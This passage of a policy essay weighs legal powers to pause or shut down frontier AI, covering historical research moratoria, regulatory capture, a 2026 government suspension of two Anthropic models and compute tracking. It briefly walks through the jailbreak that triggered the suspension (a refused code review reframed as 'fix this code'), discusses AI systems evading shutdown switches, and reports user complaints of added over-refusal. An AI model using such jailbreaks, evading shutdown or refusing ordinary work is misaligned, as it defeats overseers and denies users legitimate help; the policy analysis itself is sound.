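The cleanest solution is the fourth version of coordinated pausing, a law that requires each company to stop. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying a law, and even the plaintiffs in the September case don't object to companies asking for regulation. But a regulator would then decide when to pause and resume, and supporters of this position want to leave that decision to developers.

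Joint declarations have avoided the difficulty by requiring less of their signatories. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no common limit on risk at which a signatory would have to stop.

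### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have managed a voluntary pause before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. They were particularly worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about splicing in genes from animal viruses. Nobody had been hurt, and the letter had no legal force, but researchers are generally thought to have complied.

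The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments would stay on hold. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the rules into guidelines in 1976.

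This is good evidence that experts can stop early, on a suspicion, and agree on how to start again. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all in universities and public institutes, and a researcher who waited lost some months and perhaps a discovery. Commercial investment was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Genentech, the first company built around it, opened in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists at Asilomar had mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, and he doubted that the approach would work once companies dominated a field.

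Frontier AI also has few laboratories, perhaps fewer than recombinant DNA had in 1974, so it would be easy to bring them all together for a meeting. But these laboratories are businesses with paying customers and billions of dollars invested in the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock market listings. Once listed, either would have to explain to shareholders why it had stopped work for seven months while a competitor had not.

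## The case against creating the power

Every plan so far gives an official, a judge, a treaty body or the company itself the authority to stop AI. Opponents think this authority would do more harm than the accidents it would prevent. They fear that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves, that governments would use the power against companies they dislike, that control of strong AI would become too concentrated, and that the off switch would itself be a hazard. Hardly anyone makes all four arguments, and some who make one of them want more regulation of AI.

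### Rules that suit the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, expects this from Amodei's September plan for pacing. He accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and it has already adopted the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf thinks all of the plan's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that hindered it.

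Karpf is particularly doubtful about putting outside evaluators inside each company, because somebody has to pay them. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while those paid the same would owe their salaries to people with money in Anthropic. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they supervise, but the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

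Karpf objects to who writes the rules, and wants the government to enforce them more aggressively. Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, objects to the power itself. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), he called it outrageous that the two leading US laboratories wanted the government to push for limits on the whole sector, and considered a global gatekeeper for AI very troubling.

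A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still be a good idea, so knowing the company's motives doesn't help much in judging it. It is more useful to ask which companies each design would hurt most.

Audits, evaluators and safety cases have large fixed costs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies, which Amodei himself wants, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The AI Kill Switch Act does this with a $500 million revenue threshold, which a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach. But the exemption could shrink, because CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, redefines the covered companies each year. It must consider the burden on small businesses, but also the need to cover companies whose work could advance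 AI in national security, and a small start-up might be one of them.

The company with the most customers loses the most from a shutdown order, so a market leader has little competitive reason to want one. Rules on how companies use compute are harder on newcomers. Suppose one company has a million chips, its rival has 100,000, and both must devote 70% of them to customers. The leader still has ten times as many chips left for research. A newcomer that has bought chips but not yet found customers is worse off, because it may have to leave most of those chips idle. This part of the AI Futures Project's proposals would protect established sellers, whether or not that is the intent.

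The group's nine-month rule would probably do the opposite. A leader's main advantage is a new model that nobody else has, and the rule would stop the leader from using it for research. Rivals would lose less because their newest models are weaker. They could also pay to use the leader's nine-month-old model, unless its terms of service banned using it to build a competitor. A regulator worried about capture could override such terms.

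The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would protect existing products the most. It would let companies keep running their current models but ban almost all new ones trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so no newcomer could legally train a match for the best models on sale. The leading companies would also lose the growth their investors expect, and they have not lobbied for the treaty. But anyone mainly worried about capture should find a shutdown power or a delay on research much easier to accept than a global cap.

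### A power to punish

Karpf's remedy depends on the government enforcing the law fairly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives opponents a recent reason to doubt that it would.

In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". But on 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals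 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The government's case had some merit. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

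Anthropic lost its defence work because of the designation. A company under a shutdown order could lose all its customers at once, so the threat of one would give an official far more leverage. The AI Kill Switch Act would also send appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The September ruling concerned a different law, but it suggests that a company could not rely on those judges to question an official's fears about national security.

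The bill's wording might even cover the original dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. One of its examples of a loss of control is a system that disobeys its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. Suppose the Pentagon runs Claude, and Claude refuses to help with an autonomous weapon because Anthropic designed it to refuse. The Pentagon could say that Claude had disobeyed its operator. Anthropic would answer that Claude was pursuing a goal its developer intended. Anthropic's reading is better, but the company would still have to comply with an order unless the Secretary or a court lifted it. Congress could prevent this by stating that a refusal the developer intended is not an incident.

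Critics also worry about control of information. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that if courts did not treat a model's output as free expression, the government could dictate what models may, and even must, say. A shutdown power would not grant that authority, and none of the bill's four kinds of incident concerns a model's opinions. But a company whose main product depends on an official's goodwill might become careful about what it lets the product say about that official. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, regards access to good AI tools as part of freedom of expression. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software, helping to establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. It calls such controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse".

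Supporters of a statute reply that the government can already do most of this, with fewer limits. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that without a law the government has to rely on "ad hoc legal contortions". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order against Anthropic's models a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, says that process should include written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed deadlines, an appeal, and milder remedies before a complete shutdown. She also wants the government to have to show that the dangerous ability was not already available elsewhere.

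That reply works only if the new law replaces the old methods. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves export controls and supply chain designations as they are, so an official who could not show that an incident had occurred could use those instead. Anthropic's draft bill is better here because it would bar every other department from suspending a model and require the government to get a judge's approval first.

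Designs also differ in how much they leave to an official's judgement. The AI Futures Project concedes that its ceiling on assessed risk is "more sensitive to government malice" than its other proposals. Under a rule on compute shares, a company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but investigators could prove this more easily because they could check whether the company had kept to the percentage.

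| Design | What officials or assessors must judge | How a government could single out one company |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute for customers | Whether work is really for outside customers | Audit that company more strictly |
| Nine-month rule | Whether a model's work counts as AI research | Classify its work more strictly |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Whether an imminent threat exceeds set figures; a judge must agree | Choose whose models to take to court |
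| AI Kill Switch Act | Whether an incident has occurred, and what response is proportionate | Treat a minor event there as an incident |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | The chance of an irreversible catastrophe | Put pressure on the assessors |
| The June 2026 export order | No published standard | Send a letter to that company alone |

The group slightly overstates its case in saying that a government could not use compute rules against a particular company. Whoever sets the percentage knows which companies have many customers and which have few, and could choose a figure that hurts one of them most. Still, compute rules would be much harder to abuse than a judgement about risk.

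Uniform rules also have a drawback, because a rule that treats every company alike cannot stop one model while it is attacking hospitals. An emergency power has to target a particular company, so that company's protection depends on who can overrule the official and how quickly. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would delay the response to a real emergency by some hours. After the Pentagon case, that delay seems reasonable, perhaps with an exception that lets an official act alone for a day.

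### Who would control the strongest AI

Even a government that behaves well could acquire too much power if only a few approved bodies may build or run strong AI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses this risk in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He wants societies to be able to slow down and thinks a few years of delay could be very valuable, but his most prominent worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power.

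Carlsmith does not think the worry about centralisation applies to most domestic regulation. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, seems to have argued that restraint implies centralisation because researchers have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith answers that a regulator can grant permission without building anything itself. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them, and several manufacturers still compete. AI companies could likewise show their safety cases to a regulator, keep their methods secret from each other and continue to compete.

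Between countries this separation is much harder to keep. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable model under an international agreement. It submits a safety case full of technical secrets to an international body, some of whose staff come from China or secretly work for it. American officials would assume that the secrets had reached Beijing, where a hidden project might use them. They could respond in three ways:

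- share the research openly, which could turn rival programmes into one joint project;
- allow no further development at all, which avoids the problem but leaves no way for the halt to end;
- have one country or alliance decide for everyone and enforce its decision, perhaps with AI-powered military supremacy.

Joint development would concentrate control of AI, and so would enforcement by a dominant power. Carlsmith hopes neutral evaluators or better verification technology might offer an alternative, but he has no finished design. He is also frightened by the surveillance governments would need to be sure nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI methods. Governments could find chips and data centres because of their size, but they could not find a small team with a new idea that way.

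The draft treaty runs into this difficulty because its drafters suggest that AI development might resume through a single, globally monitored project. Whoever ran that project would control the world's most powerful technology with no competitor. Critics of concentrated power have much less reason to fear the AI Kill Switch Act or the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, because both bills would leave several companies in business.

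Unrestricted development could also concentrate power. A company whose AI improves itself fastest might gain a lead that nobody can close, and a government might use such a system to make its military dominance permanent. A slower pace would give legislatures and courts time to build checks. Carlsmith notes that even governments unconvinced by the danger of losing control of AI might want restraint, to prevent a rival from suddenly seizing supremacy. He adds that a delay could make matters worse if someone used it to accumulate power. Safety research, by contrast, is unlikely to go backwards during a pause.

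How much central power a slowdown needs depends partly on whether countries would cheat. Carlsmith thinks the AI race could be more like a stag hunt, in which each hunter will cooperate if he expects the others to. Many people instead compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's illustration, your country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. You have good reason to race if your rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

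If extinction has a value of 0 and a world your country dominates has a value of 1, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world the two countries share. Restraint is therefore better if you value the shared world at more than about 0.56. Most governments would presumably choose restraint if they believed the percentages, and they could then keep to an agreement backed by inspections, without a world authority to force them.

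But, as Carlsmith says, the percentages are only an example, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race anyway. To limit the power of any international regime, he suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and making the regime's authority expire unless members renew it. An expiry date, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks, would also help address a complaint in The AI Daily Brief that governments do not give power back once they have it.

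### The switch as a weak point

The remaining argument is more about engineering than politics. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published six days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, opens with an AI that has disabled American air traffic control while planes are in the air, changed the passwords on its own servers, and locked out the people trying to stop it. The article, whose writers describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, treats this scenario as science fiction and argues that a mandatory switch would not solve the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure.

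As their scenario shows, a shutdown switch that works through the same servers as the AI is useless once the AI controls them, so engineers would need a separate way to cut the power or the network. The bill requires the ability to shut a system down but doesn't require the shutdown mechanism to be independent of that system.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes the security argument in more detail. It compares the switch to a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in deliberately and attackers then look for. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted calls but gave investigators a way to listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year.

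The comparison with Clipper is weaker than it looks. Clipper gave the government a way into private messages, whereas under the bill the Secretary would send an order to the company, whose own staff would carry it out. The government would have no shutdown control of its own for a hacker to steal. Companies can already cut off the models they host, so attackers already have a target. CyberScoop itself acknowledges that Clipper threatened the secrecy of communications, while the bill threatens the availability of AI systems.

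The Clipper flaw let users forge the data that investigators relied on, so they could use the encryption and escape the wiretap. For AI, this suggests that a system learning to evade its switch is a more likely failure than someone breaking into the switch. That risk justifies testing the switch often, but it is a weak argument against having one.

A fast, central switch would still create some new risk. OpenAI's switch for its research machines stops all output if the control system goes down, which is the right choice for research because an interrupted experiment harms nobody. If a company used the same design for its customers, an attacker could take the whole service offline by crashing the control system, without breaking into the models. If the service instead kept running whenever the controls failed, a rogue system could escape shutdown by attacking the controls. The right choice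 may differ between a chatbot and a model that helps to run a power station.

Even a legitimate pause order could do serious damage. CyberScoop predicts that AI agents will become part of banking, power grids and water systems, where a sudden stop could disrupt one service after another. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals were among the users of an Anthropic model that went offline in June.

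The bill anticipates this by making CISA consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the case for backups or earlier versions of a model, but CISA could then require nothing. The bill also sets no minimum warning for users.

The type of backup matters too. An earlier version would help if the new model had developed a dangerous behavior, but not if an attacker had taken over the company's servers, because the earlier version would probably run on them as well. A hospital would then need another supplier, or staff who could do the work without AI. Both take months to arrange, and the AI company can't provide either on its own.

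Opponents would rather prevent the emergency. The Washington Examiner article favours rigorous testing, secure design and resilience, and the CyberScoop article calls for mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. These measures would make an emergency less likely but would not stop a system that is already causing harm. A power station that cannot run without one company's model is already at risk from an ordinary outage. Congress could answer much of the objection by requiring operators of critical services to test a fallback every year, and by requiring the Secretary to check that it is ready before ordering a complete shutdown, unless leaving the model running would be more dangerous.

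## What happened when a government ordered a suspension

The arguments for and against a shutdown power have been tested once in practice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial model already in public use.

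### From the launch to the return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to vetted organisations for defensive security work. The company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days after the launch, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

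| When (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | By Anthropic's account, the government gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose Fable 5 |
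| 26 June | The department lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Even a check at login would have missed many people, because businesses build models into their own software, and Anthropic might see only the business's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through a sales platform or coding tool.

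The government restored the models in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained suspended. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

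Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, for testing before release;
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
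- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

Only the classifier dealt with what Amazon had found. The commitments mostly concern later models, and some extend testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its "AI czar", gave the government's side on X the day after the order. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted one, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that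 the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used it. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it had exposed minor, previously known and easy for other public models to find. The company said it had received no written details of the national security concern. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release new models.

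The two sides agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before ordering one, and that Anthropic did not comply. They disagree about how much officials had explained by then and how serious the flaw was.

On the second point, the public evidence favours Anthropic. According to Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added some code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code", a request programmers routinely make. In one case the model also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned.

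Anthropic later gave the same problem to other models, and every one it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government left all of them running. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it consulted. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who thought the order was far out of proportion to them. But the government has published nothing that contradicts this evidence. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

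An administration official gave the best available answer to the question about other models, telling Axios that none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. On this view, it hardly matters that the jailbreak revealed only routine work, because Fable 5 had the full abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards and Amazon had shown that the safeguards could fail.

The two sides were therefore applying different tests, which Hoefer (2026) tries to separate in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. One test is whether a model lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. The other is whether the model has a dangerous ability at all. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily, because a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread and may act too late if it waits for proof.

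The order fails the first test on the public evidence. It is defensible under the second, but so would be an order against almost any later model of the same strength. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so an official could always find a jailbreak. A usable trigger for a suspension would have to specify how severe the jailbreak must be.

Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low for taking users beyond existing tools and high for needing little effort, since it took one ordinary sentence. Its overall score would depend on how the criteria are weighted, which Anthropic had not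 settled when it announced the scheme.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad, including software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS usually changes the rules in public, after inviting comments. But it can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling only that company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

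Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the second power before, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

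The military-intelligence power applies to a list of countries, so it is a poor fit for an order that also cut off Canadians. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it against every foreigner.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- *The weights.* These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the flaw.
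- *The outputs.* The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A ban on all use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop those particular answers.
- *Access to the running model.* Lutnick's order went this far, and the law is weakest here.

BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

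Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines Commerce's probable reply, that access does give away the technology if distillation works well enough. A foreign company could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this.

The essay answers with an older example, the reverse engineering of software. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into object code that computers can run. An engineer can sometimes slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not create a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should. The analogy is good but imperfect, because someone distilling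 a model wants its abilities and does not need to recover its weights.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later writers who knew which provisions Lutnick had cited were more sceptical. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models were back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and a suspension lasting two or three weeks may well end before a judge rules on it.

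### The order against the six parts of a mechanism

| Part | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A private report of a jailbreak, with no published standard for judging it |
| Authority | The Commerce Secretary, without a judge's approval |
| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, every customer in practice |
| Action | Customers' use of two models stopped; training continued to be legal |
| Verification | Anyone could see that Fable 5 was gone; no public record of an inspection |
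| Exit condition | None published; the two sides negotiated one |

The order worked quickly. The government acted within about a day of Amazon's call, and the public lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic obeyed although it thought the order was wrong.

The company had strong reasons to obey. It faced criminal penalties, was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It also ran the models itself, so nobody else had to cooperate. The June suspension therefore shows that the US government can quickly stop an American company from offering a model that the company hosts, if the company complies. It doesn't show what would happen if a company refused or a system resisted being shut down.

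The trigger was the weakest part of the suspension. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Among other things, they asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade him to lift the restriction and who would make that decision. An official with a prepared mechanism could have answered those four questions on the first day. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, one of the signatories, introduced the following month, would at least publish a list of incidents and provide an appeal.

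The order could have been much narrower. Anthropic's eventual fix, a classifier, blocked one kind of request and left the rest of the model running. The classifier took time to build, but the government could have asked for a temporary block on all cybersecurity questions in the meantime. That would have annoyed programmers, but it would not have affected people using Fable 5 to draft contracts. Officials might reply that they could not trust a wider filter when the existing ones had just failed, but an order about cyberattacks still did not need to stop all other work.

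The order did not cover training. Anthropic could lawfully have trained a successor to Fable 5 throughout the 18 days, and its American employees could apparently have used both suspended models to help. Foreign employees lost access for two weeks, which may have unintentionally slowed some research. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models around the time of release does not slow development at the frontier. The events of June provide almost no evidence about whether a halt on training would work or whether rivals would use it to catch up.

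Sacks did say that the suspension could end if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could block one technique but could not promise that nobody would find another, so somebody had to decide how much protection was enough. The negotiators settled on a filter that government researchers had tested and promises about future releases. This was a sensible settlement, but nobody could have planned for it on 12 June, so a hospital or bank deciding whether to wait or change suppliers had no end date or standard to go by.

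### Effects on users, defenders and allies

Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could still use the service, but without its best version. Fable 5 was more restricted when it came back. Some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often.

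Security teams lost more. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many were using it to look for weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the time for doing so was already running out and that the order shortened it further. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June. At least a few organisations seem to have kept access to Mythos throughout, on terms that neither side explained.

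The signatories feared that developers would now remove abilities that defenders rely on, a prediction that is difficult to test. Nobody has identified a break-in that Mythos would have prevented during those weeks, or an attack that the suspension stopped. Both sides of the debate cite this case, even though the harm and benefit to security are both unknown.

The loss was clearer for allied governments. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could no longer join the programme it had been invited to, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". He and others called for "sovereign AI", meaning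 models and computing power under a country's own control.

A week before the order, President Trump signed a memorandum to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do the same to America's allies. If those allies respond by building their own frontier models, any later coordinated pause will have to include more governments and companies.

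The order probably influenced other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, calling this a "short-term step". A voluntary review scheme had existed since 2 June, but companies had much more reason to volunteer after the Anthropic case. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

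### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has run a slower and more orderly suspension. On 17 October 2014, it stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function research, which alters a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. A series of safety lapses at government laboratories prompted the pause, according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, published by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2014. That summer, workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and staff at another federal agency had possibly been exposed to live anthrax.

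The terms were public from the start, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a history of these rules, describes them. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. It bound every federal agency, so a researcher could not avoid the pause by applying to another. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause was to last until the government finished a broad review and adopted a new policy.

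The suspension halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to The Blaze (2017), citing *The New York Times*. The other eleven stayed stopped. The high share of exemptions could mean that the original scope was too wide or that agencies were too lenient, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, the government could correct the scope without ending the whole pause, an option Anthropic's customers lacked for the first two weeks.

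The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the change, though some thought the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish risky findings responsibly.

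Publishing the condition for ending a pause prevents arbitrary decisions, but it does not make the pause short. The researchers had a clear condition but could do little to meet it. Even a laboratory with an excellent safety record had to wait for the policy, whereas Anthropic could shorten its own suspension by repairing the model.

This pause also covered research itself, which the order against Anthropic did not. The government did not need inspectors in every laboratory because it was funding the work, though scientists with private money could legally continue. It does not have this leverage over the training of frontier models, which companies fund with money from investors and customers.

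## Whether a halt on training could be checked and enforced

A government that does not fund frontier training would have to halt it by controlling something else every developer needs, and most proposals focus on chips. Anyone who has a finished model can copy it, and researchers can email each other ideas for better ones, but a large training run requires thousands of chips.

Few companies can make those chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the advanced processors, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a data centre, and halt production if the tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret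 factory for such chips in the next few years. Chips that have already been sold are much harder to find.

### How many chips a training run takes

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that capacity used, and the length of the run in seconds. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) would need about 2,900 chips.

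| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power they draw | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | 9½ months |
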